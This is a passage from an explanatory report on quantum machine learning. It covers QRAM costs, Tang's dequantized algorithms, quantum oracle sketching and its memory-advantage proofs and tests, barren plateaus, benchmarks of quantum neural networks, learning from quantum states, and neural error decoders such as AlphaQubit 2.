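*Quantum random access memory* (QRAM) is a proposed device for meeting the first condition. It would let a quantum computer look up stored classical data in superposition. If the address register holds an equal superposition of all addresses i, one look-up produces an equal superposition of the pairs (i, T_i), where T_i is the number stored at address i. The quantum method for grouping training data by similarity also needs QRAM.

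An ordinary memory sends each request along one path to one cell. A QRAM has to respond to every address in the superposition, so each look-up involves every cell. Jaques and Rattew (2023) conclude in *QRAM* that the total work of a look-up will probably always be at least proportional to the size of the memory. The operations can run in parallel, which keeps the look-up fast but requires an enormous amount of hardware. A memory for the 10^13 tokens of a large training set would perform at least 10^13 operations per look-up.

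In today's designs, classical electronics control every operation on a qubit. A QRAM with N cells would therefore need roughly N small classical processors, which could work on the original problem themselves. According to Jaques and Rattew, these processors would find collisions (two inputs with the same output) as fast as the quantum computer they control. For inverting a matrix, the quantum computer's exponential advantage would shrink to a polynomial one at best.

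A *passive* QRAM would avoid this overhead by letting a signal travel through the device without outside control, as light travels through a fixed set of mirrors. This rules out active error correction, so every component would have to be almost free of noise. The device would also have to work with the main computer's logical qubits, although it can act only on physical ones. Jaques and Rattew found problems of this kind in every proposal they examined. They still expect small QRAM circuits to be useful in chemistry and arithmetic, where looking up a number can replace a more demanding calculation.

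Experiments are at a very early stage. EconoTimes' *Zhejiang University Team Demonstrates Bucket-Brigade QRAM on Superconducting Chip* (2026) describes a device that routes requests through a branching tree of quantum switches. Its look-ups had a fidelity of 0.809 with four stored bits and 0.604 with eight.

### Tang's classical algorithm

Even ignoring the resources QRAM needs, many of the proposed speedups turned out not to be exponential. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products. The data form a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each product. The algorithm assumes that the matrix is approximately *low rank*, meaning that a small number k of taste patterns explains most of it. It finds a good product for a given user in time that grows only with a power of log N and a power of k, exponentially faster than any classical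 method known at the time.

Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate working with Aaronson, tried to prove that no classical algorithm could do the same, but in 2018 she found one. The quantum algorithm relied on a data structure that prepares quantum states quickly. Tang argues in *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* that a fair comparison should give the classical algorithm similar help. Her algorithm can read any entry of a vector x, learn the vector's length, and draw a random position with probability proportional to the square of the entry there. These are the same probabilities as when measuring a quantum state that encodes x.

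With this access, a program can estimate the overlap of two very long vectors from a few entries. It draws a position i from x, calculates y_i/x_i times the squared length of x, and averages the results over many draws. For x = (3, 4) and y = (2, 1), the squared length of x is 25. The first position comes up with probability 9/25 and gives 16.67, and the second comes up with probability 16/25 and gives 6.25. The average weighted by these probabilities is 10, the correct overlap (3 × 2 + 4 × 1). The number of draws needed depends on the desired precision but not on the number of entries in the vectors. Similar sampling finds the few important patterns in a low-rank matrix.

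*Dequantization* means finding a classical algorithm that matches a quantum one up to a polynomial factor when it has comparable access to the data. Besides recommendation, Tang lists dequantized algorithms for principal component analysis (finding the directions in which data vary most), measuring the distance from a point to a cluster, and solving low-rank linear systems. In *On the quantum computational complexity of classical linear dynamics*, Sakamoto and Fujii (2026) extend dequantization to simulating classical physical systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours, for short simulated times.

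The exponential speedup remains for sparse, well-conditioned linear systems that are not of low rank. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd had shown that a fast classical algorithm for these would let classical computers simulate any quantum computer efficiently, which few experts think possible. Sampling from the Fourier transform of a long vector also remains hard for classical computers, because any classical method needs a number of look-ups proportional to the vector's length. Smaller, polynomial speedups may remain even for low-rank data. Tang notes that the dequantized algorithms had large errors and high-degree polynomial running times, so they were not ready to replace standard software. She concludes that quantum speedups in machine learning are "likely limited to highly specialized data".

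### Building an oracle from a stream of samples

Zhao and colleagues replace the QRAM with *quantum oracle sketching*, which builds an approximate oracle from a stream of classical samples, using each sample once. The method relies on the *phase* of an amplitude, which is its angle as a complex number. A quantum computer can shift the phase without changing the amplitude's size. A shift of π (180 degrees) multiplies the amplitude by −1, which is the sign flip that Grover's algorithm performs on a marked item.

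Consider a table with eight cells, some of them marked, and an oracle that should flip the sign of every marked cell. Three qubits are enough to number the cells. The samples arrive in random order, and each consists of a cell number and whether that cell is marked. With 800 samples, the computer turns the amplitude of a marked cell by 8π/800, or π/100, each time the cell comes up. It does nothing for unmarked cells and then discards the sample. Each cell comes up about 100 times, so a marked cell's phase ends near π. One run might look like this:

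| Cell | Marked | Times sampled | Final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 96 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 109 | 1.09π |
| 3 | no | 101 | 0 |
| 4 | no | 88 | 0 |
| 5 | yes | 97 | 0.97π |
| 6 | no | 112 | 0 |
| 7 | yes | 103 | 1.03π |
| 8 | no | 94 | 0 |

The number of times a cell comes up has a standard deviation of 9.4, so a marked cell's phase is typically wrong by about 0.094π, or 17 degrees. Gülbahar (2026) shows in *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* that the typical error is at most π√(N/M) for N cells and M samples. The effect on the final measurement is smaller because phases are as likely to be too large as too small, so the errors largely cancel on average. In one use of the oracle, they change the probability of any measurement result by at most π²N/M, which is about ten percentage points for 800 samples and one point for 8,000.

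Although the samples come in random order, the error in the quantum state is proportional only to N/M, where N is the number of cells and M is the number of samples. This is because samples of different cells act on separate amplitudes. For random operations in general, the error is proportional to N²/M, so a single query to a table with a million cells would take on the order of a trillion samples.

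Most algorithms query their oracle many times, and each query needs fresh samples. The errors add up, so each query in a ten-query algorithm must be ten times more accurate. In the example, each query takes 8,000 samples and the whole algorithm takes 80,000, a hundred times as many as for one query. The total is proportional to NQ²/ε for Q queries and error ε, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the Q² scaling.

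This rules out Grover's search, which would need several hundred billion samples to make 804 queries on a list of about a million items. A classical program could wait for the marked item to appear, which takes about a million samples and hardly any memory. Algorithms like the one for linear systems are much better suited, because the number of queries they make barely grows with N. Zhao and colleagues extend the method from marked cells to the vectors and sparse matrices these algorithms use. The operations for different samples now interfere with each other, but the number of samples follows the same formula, apart from logarithmic factors.

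### Reading out a classifier

The main application is sorting items into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Each item is a list of D numbers called *features*, such as how often each word occurs, and most of them are zero. A *linear classifier* gives each feature a weight, multiplies a new item's features by their weights, and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. The best weights solve a system of linear equations, so the quantum computer can prepare a state whose amplitudes encode all D weights.

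Reading out every weight would take too long, but a prediction needs only one sum, the overlap between the weights and the new item. An ordinary measurement would give the square of this overlap and lose its sign, which is the prediction. The quantum computer therefore puts an extra qubit into a superposition, with one branch linked to the weights and the other to a reference state. The two branches interfere, so the measurement results depend on the sign.

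*Classical shadows* make the results reusable. The quantum computer prepares the state many times, measures it in a randomly chosen way each time and stores the outcomes. A classical program can later use these records to estimate the state's overlap with any sparse item, meaning one with few nonzero features, so further predictions don't require the quantum computer. The records take up memory that grows only as a power of log D. They are too few to reconstruct all the weights, and they only allow predictions for sparse items that are not too close to the boundary between the classes.

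### What the classification theorem proves

Let X be the N-by-D matrix of features for N training items, and y the list of their labels, each +1 or −1. The classifier uses the weights w that minimise

‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

where the second term, with a fixed number λ, discourages large weights. For a new item x′, it predicts the sign of x′ · w. Zhao and colleagues prove that a quantum computer can make this prediction with

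- about N samples, up to logarithmic factors, and
- a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log D,

whereas no classical machine with memory of order D^0.99 can do so from that many samples. Any other exponent below 1 would also work. The data must be sparse and well-conditioned, the weights must fit the labels to some extent, and the new item must not lie too close to the boundary. There is a similar theorem for principal components. If the training data keep changing while the underlying rule stays roughly the same, a classical machine with too little memory needs more samples than any polynomial in N.

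The proof divides the stream into blocks of about N samples and scatters each useful piece of information across several blocks. A classical machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next. After M samples it has crossed about M/N boundaries, so it has gathered at most S × M/N useful bits. If a classical algorithm needs Q_C queries to solve the problem, the machine has to gather about that many bits. The quantum computer uses NQ² samples, so a classical machine with the same number of samples needs S to be at least about Q_C/Q². For Grover's search this ratio is about 1, so there is no memory advantage. For *Forrelation*, a problem about the relation between one function and the Fourier transform of another, Q is a small constant and Q_C is almost N. Zhao and colleagues then show how to disguise such a problem as a set of training data.

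The theorem thus rules out a low-memory classical method that works on every data set meeting the conditions, but one could still work on film reviews, which aren't constructed around a Forrelation problem. Unlike many earlier quantum learning algorithms with proven advantages, the quantum method isn't restricted to the artificial data sets in the proof. How much memory it would save on real data has to be measured.

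### The tests on film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues compared memory requirements on film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and on gene activity in about 68,000 human blood cells. For the reviews, the classifier had to separate positive from negative ones. For the cells, it had to tell two cell types apart, and the team averaged the accuracy over 100 random pairs of types. A second task was to find the first principal component. The comparison covered three ways of handling the data:

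| Method | What it keeps in memory | How the team counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-matrix software, or quantum algorithms with QRAM | The whole data set | One unit per nonzero entry |
| Classical streaming | The weights, usually after merging features at random to save space | At least one unit per remaining feature |
| Quantum oracle sketching | A quantum state | One unit per logical qubit, plus one stored number |

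The classifier needs 2 log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 3 qubits, with each logarithm rounded up, where N is the number of items, D is the number of features, and s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column. For 50,000 items, 100,000 features and s = 30,000, this gives 54 qubits, and doubling all three numbers adds only three more. In the tests, the quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. At the same performance, it used about six orders of magnitude fewer units than the methods that store all the data, and about four orders fewer than the streaming methods.

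The team calculated the exact solution with ordinary software and took its accuracy as the quantum result, because the quantum algorithm provably approaches that solution. They didn't use a quantum computer or simulate the full 60-qubit circuits on a classical one, which would be infeasible. The qubit numbers come from the formula. The team also simulated the construction of small oracles, and the number of samples required closely matched the theory.

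The units also differ greatly in price. Four orders of magnitude more than 60 units is 600,000 stored numbers, or about 5 megabytes, and six orders more is 60 million, or about half a gigabyte. A phone has enough memory for either, while each logical qubit takes hundreds or thousands of physical qubits. These tests are therefore evidence about how memory requirements grow, but using a quantum computer at this size would not save anything.

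The classical competitors were general-purpose methods. Zhao and colleagues also tried two that were more elaborate and learned which features to store exactly. These raised accuracy by up to seven percentage points at medium memory sizes but by at most 0.2 points at the largest sizes. They still needed more than 10,000 stored numbers to match the quantum method on both data sets. The team did not test methods tuned to a particular data set, leaving those for future work.

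In *Quantum Computing for Network Security Classification*, Li, Nehru and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same qubit formula to three collections of network traffic, where the task is to recognise attacks. They then removed features that occurred in few samples and measured the accuracy again. The quantum computer's estimated memory stayed far below the memory needed to store all the data. But a streaming classifier keeps just one number per feature, so an exponential saving in D matters little when a few dozen features are enough. After strong filtering, the streaming classifier sometimes needed less memory than the quantum computer.

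### Running time and live data

A classical machine with enough memory for the data would in theory take about as long as the quantum computer, and in practice it would probably be faster because its operations are faster. The quantum method's constant factors may also be large. Zhao and colleagues mention that a simple estimate from their bounds could require on the order of 10^8 passes through the data, while the classical streaming methods came close to their final accuracy within tens of passes. They consider such estimates too pessimistic because a classifier can be right even when its oracle is inaccurate, but the true number is unknown.

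The time limit also restricts how useful the memory saving can be. A quantum computer that took in a million samples per second, with no repetition, would process about 3 × 10^13 in a year. Storing one number for each would take about 250 terabytes, a small amount for a large data centre. *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, Zhao's article in Quantum Frontiers, states that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but that this would require data sets and processing times on the same scale.

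The saving would matter more where data arrive too fast to store. Quantum Frontiers cites the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes per hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. But one petabyte per hour is about 280 billion bytes per second, and superconducting machines complete only about a million rounds of error correction per second. Many of the operations in oracle sketching can be done in any order, so parallel hardware might narrow the gap.

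*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examines what the method requires of real machines. The quantum state must last until the final sample arrives, and each new sample must control a computation that is already running, which most current cloud services do not allow. Markidis therefore built an offline version, in which a classical computer collects the samples and compiles them into a fixed circuit. This version produces the same oracle but loses the guaranteed memory advantage, because the classical computer has to store a description of the circuit.

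The circuits were also far too long for Helios, which can run circuits of about 1,500 operations. Selecting one of 512 cells involves all nine qubits that number them, so a single sample took about 1,000 two-qubit operations. 1,024 samples would therefore take about a million, which merging repeated turns of the same cell reduced to between 398,000 and 917,000, depending on the number of queries. Markidis compiled the circuits in a simple way, and better methods should shorten them.

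The number of samples needed was more encouraging. In a simulated test, the task was to match each of 32 artificial DNA sequences with another from the same family. The sequences contained 16,288 short segments in total. With one query, 8,192 random samples of these segments gave 99% correct matches, even though the oracle was still approximate. With eight queries, 16,384 samples gave more than 98%.

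The choice of tasks also limits how useful the results are to AI developers. Linear classifiers and principal components were standard tools before deep learning, and Quantum Frontiers acknowledges that the results do not yet imply any immediate use for large language models. A linear classifier could help select training text, but developers already store that text and have enough memory to classify it.

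### Later work on quantum memory

Two papers from autumn 2026 examine when a small quantum memory is better than a classical one. Gülbahar considers many sensors that report their readings and then erase them. An aerial survey later shows which sensors are neighbours, and the task is to estimate how often neighbours disagree. For N sensors, the quantum receiver needs a number of qubits proportional to log N, while any classical receiver needs at least on the order of √N bits in the worst case. The advantage disappears if the survey is available beforehand, because a classical receiver can then pick a few neighbouring pairs and store only their readings. Even when the survey comes later, √N bits is not much for a classical computer. For a trillion sensors it is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, leaving out constants.

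In *Four Ways to Stream*, Voronova (2026) studies what happens when users ask a quantum memory many questions. In her main example, the memory holds a string of N bits, and each question comes with a list of pairs of positions. The computer has to report whether the two bits are equal for one pair on the list, and any pair will do. A state of about log N qubits can answer one such question, but the measurement destroys it. Voronova proves that if all the data arrive before the questions, m questions require a number of qubits proportional to m, for m up to about √N. If the data keep arriving in random order between the questions, the computer can rebuild its state each time, and about log N × log m qubits are enough. Classical algorithms still need on the order of √N bits.

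The order of the data matters for classical algorithms too. Several earlier proofs of a quantum memory advantage assume the worst possible order, in which a program sees all the data before it learns which items matter. Voronova points out that in random order a classical program can often wait for the few items it needs, and for one well-known graph problem the proven quantum advantage then disappears. Zhao and colleagues' theorems avoid this weakness because they assume random samples. Voronova also proves that for some other graph problems, such as telling many long cycles from half as many cycles of twice the length, a quantum computer needs memory proportional to the size of the graph even in random order, just as a classical one does.

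## Quantum neural networks and quantum data

A linear classifier has a single best solution, which quantum oracle sketching prepares directly. Modern AI developers instead train a flexible model step by step, and a quantum neural network is a quantum circuit trained in the same way. These networks have not clearly outperformed classical ones on text, images or tables. The evidence of an advantage is much stronger for *quantum data*, which are quantum states from an experiment, a sensor or a simulation.

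### Training a quantum circuit

One training step has four parts:

1. **Encode the input.** The circuit turns each input number into a rotation of a qubit. The brightness of a pixel, for example, can set the angle.
2. **Apply the trainable gates.** These are further rotations with adjustable angles, alternating with two-qubit gates that entangle the qubits.
3. **Measure.** The computer runs the circuit many times and reads out one qubit, counting a 0 as +1 and a 1 as −1. The average is the prediction.
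4. **Update.** A classical computer changes every angle slightly to reduce the error, as in ordinary training.

The update requires the slope of the average with respect to each angle. For the usual rotation gates, the average f depends on any single angle θ as a simple wave, a + b cos θ + c sin θ. The *parameter-shift rule* follows from this:

f′(θ) = [f(θ + π/2) − f(θ − π/2)] / 2

The rule is exact even though the two points are far apart. For example, if a qubit starts as 0 and rotates by θ, then f = cos θ. At 60 degrees, the rule uses the values of f at 150 and −30 degrees, which are −0.866 and 0.866. Half their difference is −0.866, the correct slope.

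Estimating the slope for each parameter takes two separate circuits. With 1,000 runs per circuit, the statistical error of a slope is about 0.02. A network with a million parameters needs two billion runs per training step, which takes 23 days at a millisecond per run. At a microsecond per run, the step takes 33 minutes, but 100,000 steps would still take more than six years. A classical network gets all its slopes from one backward pass, which takes only a few times as long as a prediction. That pass reuses stored intermediate results, whereas measuring a quantum circuit halfway through destroys its state.

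### Barren plateaus

Using fewer runs saves time only if the slopes are large enough to stand out from the statistical noise. In many circuits they are far too small. For a deep circuit with randomly chosen angles on n qubits, the variance of a slope shrinks roughly like 1/2^n, so a typical slope is about the square root of that. Distinguishing a slope g from zero takes around 1/g² runs:

| Qubits | Typical slope | Runs for one slope | Time at a millisecond per run |
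|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 0.00003 | 1 billion | 12 days |
| 50 | 0.00000003 | 10^15 | 36,000 years |

Researchers call such a training landscape a *barren plateau*. *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to the number of dimensions. The circuit's average output is the overlap of two vectors, one describing the input state and the other describing the measured quantity, traced backwards through the circuit. Both have 4^n components, and two random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is close to zero for nearly every choice of angles.

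A designer can avoid the plateau by keeping the second vector in a much smaller space. Suppose the qubits are in a line, the circuit has five layers of gates between neighbours, and the computer measures one qubit. At most ten qubits can influence the result, so the slopes don't shrink as the designer adds qubits. But a classical computer can then simulate those ten qubits and ignore the rest. If the input state is too complicated to calculate, a quantum computer can first measure copies of it, and the classical computer can then do all the training.

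Cerezo and colleagues found that this argument applied to every widely used method they examined for avoiding barren plateaus. A later example is the quantum convolutional network, a circuit modelled on the classical networks that recognise images. Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) write in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* that the network's slopes shrink only polynomially, but that classical programs can simulate it once they have suitable measurements of the data.

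The argument rests on a pattern across many cases and has not been proved as a general theorem. A well-chosen starting point might lie in a steep region of a mostly flat landscape. A classical simulation that runs in polynomial time can still be too slow in practice. Cerezo and colleagues also constructed a circuit without a barren plateau for which they know no classical simulation, though they call it highly contrived.

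### Networks that are trainable and still have an advantage

*Arbitrary Polynomial Separations in Trainable Quantum Machine Learning*, published by Anschuetz and Gao in the journal *Quantum* in January 2026, presents a more systematic exception. It constructs quantum networks that are efficient to train and need less memory than any classical neural network for a certain task with sequences. The proof covers transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and does not rely on unproven assumptions. The memory saving can be a polynomial of any chosen degree. With degree three, a quantum memory of size 100 would correspond to a classical one of about a million, ignoring constant factors.

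A million units of classical memory cost very little, so a saving of this size would not justify the expense of a quantum computer. The result is more useful as a hint about where to look for other quantum advantages. The advantage here comes from *contextuality*, which means that quantum measurements cannot all have preset results that are independent of what else the experimenter measures. Anschuetz and Gao compare this to words whose meaning depends on context and suggest that quantum models may suit ambiguous sequences. Their theorem concerns a constructed task, so it does not establish that quantum models have an advantage on human language.

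*Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) describes a quantum network that generates new samples. It takes a string of bits and returns a random string, with probabilities that depend on the input. The more zeros the input contains, the harder it is for a classical computer to produce strings with the right probabilities. However, a classical computer can work out the circuit's angles piece by piece from examples that cover many different inputs. Training is therefore classical, and only generating new samples requires a quantum computer.

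The team tested this on a Google chip with 68 qubits and 12 layers of operations, which is equivalent to a shallow circuit on 816 qubits. It also trained transformers and decision trees on the same examples. These classical models did well on small problems but fell far behind the quantum model on larger ones. The comparison favoured the quantum model, which had the right form from the start because the training data came from a circuit of the same family.

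The experiment with 816 effective qubits could also be simulated classically. For a harder case, the team reinterpreted an earlier random-circuit experiment on 67 qubits as a trained network with 34,304 effective qubits. About a million samples would be enough to learn this network, and the team estimates that the Frontier supercomputer would need more than 18,000 years to match its output. This is a strong argument that a quantum model can be both easy to train and hard to imitate, but nobody has yet found a natural data set that such a model describes well.

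Other recent proofs have similar restrictions. Pirnay, Jerbi and colleagues (2026), in *An unconditional distribution learning advantage with shallow quantum circuits*, prove that fixed-depth quantum circuits can learn to generate a distribution that fixed-depth classical circuits cannot, though deeper classical circuits may be able to. Lewis, Gilboa and McClean (2025), in *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions*, give a fast quantum method for learning artificial neurons with a periodic response, which classical gradient-based training fails to learn. Their proof covers several more realistic data distributions, whereas earlier proofs of this kind required uniformly distributed data. But the algorithm needs access to the examples in superposition, so loading classical data is still difficult.

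### Benchmarks on ordinary data

PostQuantum's *Quantum Machine Learning in 2026* reviews three recent studies on ordinary data, by Sheoran and colleagues, by Vhaduri and colleagues, and by the bank HSBC with IBM:

| Study | Data | Quantum method | Classical baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheoran, December 2025 | Five standard data sets | Three kinds of quantum classifier | Logistic regression, random forest and others | Logistic regression best on three sets, random forest on one, a quantum classifier on one |
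| Vhaduri, May 2026 | Handwritten digits | Simulated quantum network with 94% fewer parameters | Classical neural network | Running time of 121,000 seconds against 98 |
| HSBC and IBM, September 2025 | Bond trades | Classical models with extra inputs from an IBM quantum chip | The same models without them | Test scores up to 34% better |

The trainable circuit in the study by Sheoran and colleagues did much worse than logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in use. It classified only 14% to 23% of wines correctly among three types, and it scored below 50% on both tasks with two classes. The long running time in the second study reflects the work of simulating a quantum computer, so it does not indicate how fast real hardware would be. Still, it shows that a model with fewer parameters can take longer to run.

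The bond-trading result is the most interesting of the three because it used real hardware and realistic data, but the improvement disappeared when the team replaced the noisy chip with an exact simulation. Random noise can help a classical model, and the experiment did not rule out that ordinary random numbers would have worked as well. PostQuantum concludes that no quantum method has a widely accepted advantage on ordinary business data.

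Good classical baselines can also do surprisingly well on problems made for quantum models. Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2021), in *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, found a significant quantum advantage over some classical models in tests with up to 30 qubits, but on data sets they had engineered to maximize it.

Small benchmarks cannot show how well large quantum networks would perform. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a fault-tolerant quantum computer could run any classical network, with some extra memory and operations. A developer could then insert quantum gates that initially do nothing, and continue training the network. The combined model could represent everything the original could, and possibly more. But Gundlach and colleagues' overhead of 10^13 would still apply to all the classical operations.

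### Learning from quantum states

When the data are quantum states, a classical learner has to measure each state separately, so it gets less information than a quantum learner, in addition to having less computing power. *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021; published in *Science* in 2022) is the starting point for experiments on this.

The task is to recognise a pattern hidden in many copies of a state of n qubits. A qubit can be measured in three basic ways, called X, Y and Z, each of which gives +1 or −1. The pattern assigns one of these measurements to each qubit or leaves the qubit out. If an experimenter follows the pattern and multiplies the results, the product has the same sign in 97.5% of tries. For any other pattern, the sign is random. There are 4^n patterns, or about a trillion for 20 qubits. After all the measurements, the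 experimenters announce two patterns, and the learner has to pick the real one.

A conventional experiment measures each copy separately, so the learner has to choose between X, Y and Z for every qubit before knowing the candidates. Huang and colleagues prove that this approach needs on the order of 2^n copies. A quantum computer can store two copies and perform a *Bell measurement* on each pair of matching qubits, which gives a separate product for the two X values, the two Y values and the two Z values at once. When the learner multiplies the products that belong to the real pattern, the result is +1 in about 95% of tries, compared with 50% for a wrong pattern. A few pairs of copies are therefore enough for any n, if the hardware is perfect.

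The team ran this on Google's Sycamore chip, with up to 20 qubits for the state and 20 for the stored copy. Two-qubit operations failed 0.5% to 1.5% of the time, and readout failed 3% to 7% of the time. A classical neural network, trained only on noiseless simulations with fewer than eight qubits, interpreted the results. When the state had ten or more qubits, the conventional method could not reach 70% accuracy with 5,000 copies. Liu, Brunel and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform*, put the saving in the Google experiment at a factor of about 10^5.

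A faster classical computer cannot close this gap, because the separate measurements do not contain the necessary information. The experiment's main weakness is that the team prepared the states on the quantum chip itself. In a real application, the states would have to come from a physical system outside the computer.

Two later experiments used signals closer to those of real sensors. Liu and colleagues sent 100 pulses of light through a process that shifted them at random, and kept an entangled partner of each pulse for comparison. They needed about 10^7 samples to learn the distribution of the shifts. By extrapolation from smaller cases, the same method without entanglement would have needed 7 × 10^18 samples, 11.8 orders of magnitude more. The proven limit for all methods without entanglement gives a smaller margin of about five orders of magnitude, and it applies to a broader task than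 the one they performed. The team therefore added a guessing game to which the limit does apply, and demonstrated an advantage there too.

Kannan, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage for learning signals with a single qubit*, used only one qubit, connected to a microwave cavity that served as the sensor. The task was to detect fine ripples in the distribution of a classical signal. The device reached 70% accuracy with about 100 measurements, roughly 10^7 times fewer than any conventional quantum sensor with the same energy would need. A conventional sensor could match this by using more energy. In simulations of a wireless receiver for weak signals, the method needed about 10,000 times fewer measurements than a classical receiver. This is probably the most practical form of the advantage, since it needs no large quantum computer and its output is ordinary data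 that any AI system could use.

### How much noise the advantage survives

Noise can eliminate the advantage. In *Noise threshold for learning with quantum memory* (2026), Chen, Xiao and colleagues consider entangled pairs in which one qubit probes an unknown process while the other is stored in memory. Noise in the memory reduces the correlations in X, Y and Z to a fraction η of their original strength. They prove that for methods that start from fully entangled pairs, an exponential advantage is possible only if 3η² exceeds 1, so η must be above 0.577. A simple Bell measurement needs η above 0.630, and error-correcting codes can work down to about 0.580.

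The team tested the effect of noise with nine entangled pairs on a superconducting chip, using noise that weakens only two of the three correlations. When those two correlations kept 88% of their strength, the quantum method needed about 21 times fewer tries than learning without a memory. At 56%, it needed more than twice as many tries as learning without a memory. The advantage began to grow with the number of pairs when the two correlations kept 63.6% of their strength, as predicted from the chip's measured errors.

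*Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calculates what current hardware could achieve on a different task. Each state has 2^n amplitudes of equal size, one for each n-bit string, and a hidden rule gives every amplitude a plus or minus sign. The learner has to name two strings that differ in certain positions and report whether their signs match. For example, if the positions are the last two of four, 0100 and 0111 are such a pair. The positions are the same for every state, so the learner can find them from training examples.

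A quantum learner then runs a short circuit in which the two amplitudes of each pair interfere. Each copy of the state gives an answer for one random pair. A *measure-first* learner has to measure every copy in a fixed way before using the training labels, and then reconstruct the signs from the statistics. The table shows how long it would need to come within one percentage point of the quantum learner's accuracy, at a microsecond per copy:

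| Noise in the input state, per qubit | Quantum hardware | Qubits | Measuring time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, any of three types | Two-qubit error of 1%, short coherence time | about 30 | a few hours |
| 5%, random phase changes | Better connections or longer coherence time | about 30 | days |
| 5%, random phase changes | Better connections or longer coherence time | about 40 | years |
| 10%, energy loss | Better connections or longer coherence time | 30 | at least a year |

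The first three rows apply when the two strings differ in half of their positions. A year corresponds to about 3 × 10^13 copies, whereas the quantum learner uses one copy per answer. However, by Danaci and colleagues' formula, energy loss of 10% on 30 qubits limits the quantum learner's accuracy to only about 60%, even before the circuit adds its own errors. The advantage remains large because this type of noise harms the measure-first methods even more.

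These are predictions, because the team did not run the task on a quantum computer. It simulated the quantum circuits with up to 22 qubits and the measure-first methods with up to 15, then extrapolated. The measure-first methods included one designed for this task, but a better one could reduce the margin. Danaci and colleagues also describe the problem as contrived.

The same criticism applies to much of the field. According to *Noisy quantum learning theory*, nearly all known exponential advantages involve complex patterns across many qubits. Many quantities that physicists care about, such as the energy of a material, are sums of terms that each involve only a few particles, and separate measurements can estimate these quantities efficiently. Useful quantum data are also hard to obtain. Most quantum sensors today use single particles or large collections of independent ones, and Tomašev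 and colleagues note that transferring a state from a sensor to a quantum computer is still difficult.

### Quantum simulations as training data

Quantum simulations of molecules and materials could also supply training data for classical networks, which would then make predictions for similar cases at ordinary computing speed. Tomašev and colleagues suspect this will be quantum computers' first contribution to AI with a real-world impact.

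The benefit would go to AI systems that predict chemical and physical behaviour. Better data could help them estimate how fast a reaction runs on a metal catalyst, how a molecule responds to light, or whether a new material is magnetic or superconducting. In these areas, accurate calculations are often impractical and precise measurements can be difficult. More reliable predictions would help AI systems that search for new catalysts, batteries or drugs. An AI agent could also run a calculation directly on a quantum computer, much as agents now use other software.

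A classical model can learn from quantum data to predict something a classical computer cannot calculate. For example, suppose a property of a material depends on one adjustable angle x as a + b cos x + c sin x, the wave formula from the parameter-shift rule. Calculating a, b and c from the laws of physics might take a classical computer longer than the age of the universe. But a quantum computer's results at 0, 90 and 180 degrees are enough to solve for all three. A pocket calculator can then predict the property at any angle.

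The example also shows the limits of learning from data. With ten independent angles, the formula can have 3^10 = 59,049 coefficients, so the model needs many more examples unless most of the coefficients are negligible. Some problems seem to have no such shortcut. Researchers believe, for instance, that factoring large numbers stays hard for a classical computer even with a list of solved examples. *Exponential quantum advantages in learning quantum observables from classical data* (Molteni, Gyurik and Dunjko, 2026) studies the more physical task of learning an unknown measurable quantity from recorded results. It identifies cases in which classical learning is efficient and others in which a quantum learner has a provable advantage.

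Quantum data would add little where classical simulation is already accurate. *Density functional theory*, the standard approximate method in chemistry, routinely handles hundreds of atoms, and more precise classical methods give very accurate energies for many small molecules. Neural networks can also represent quantum states, which extends the range of classical simulation. Two cases are the hardest to simulate. One is large systems in which many electrons strongly influence one another, which Tomašev and colleagues describe as a formidable challenge for neural networks. The other is the behaviour of quantum systems over long times, where numerical errors build up.

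The speed of quantum computers would limit how much data they could supply. Proctor and colleagues estimate that calculating one energy level of FeMoco would take five days. At that rate, one machine would produce 73 results a year, whereas classical data sets in chemistry contain millions of approximate calculations. A developer would probably train a model on the classical data first, then use the few quantum results to correct it where the approximations fail.

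## What AI does for quantum computing, and against it

Quantum computers have so far done little for AI, but AI already helps researchers build and run them. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems decoded errors on live chips, tuned hardware, found new error-correcting codes and cut the resources some circuits need several-fold. AI also made classical computers better at the chemistry problems that are supposed to be the strongest use for quantum computers.

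### Decoding errors

Standard decoders are fast on the *surface code*, the grid-shaped code on Google's chips, but they only approximate the best answer. A neural network can learn a particular machine's noise from examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit did this with high accuracy in 2024, but it was too slow to keep up with the microsecond error-correction rounds of a superconducting chip.

*A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaQubit 2, the successor to AlphaQubit. The network keeps a list of numbers for each check and updates it as new results arrive. Transformer layers then combine information from different checks, because one error usually triggers several of them. Finally, the network outputs the probability that the logical qubit has flipped. The team trained it on many millions of simulated examples.

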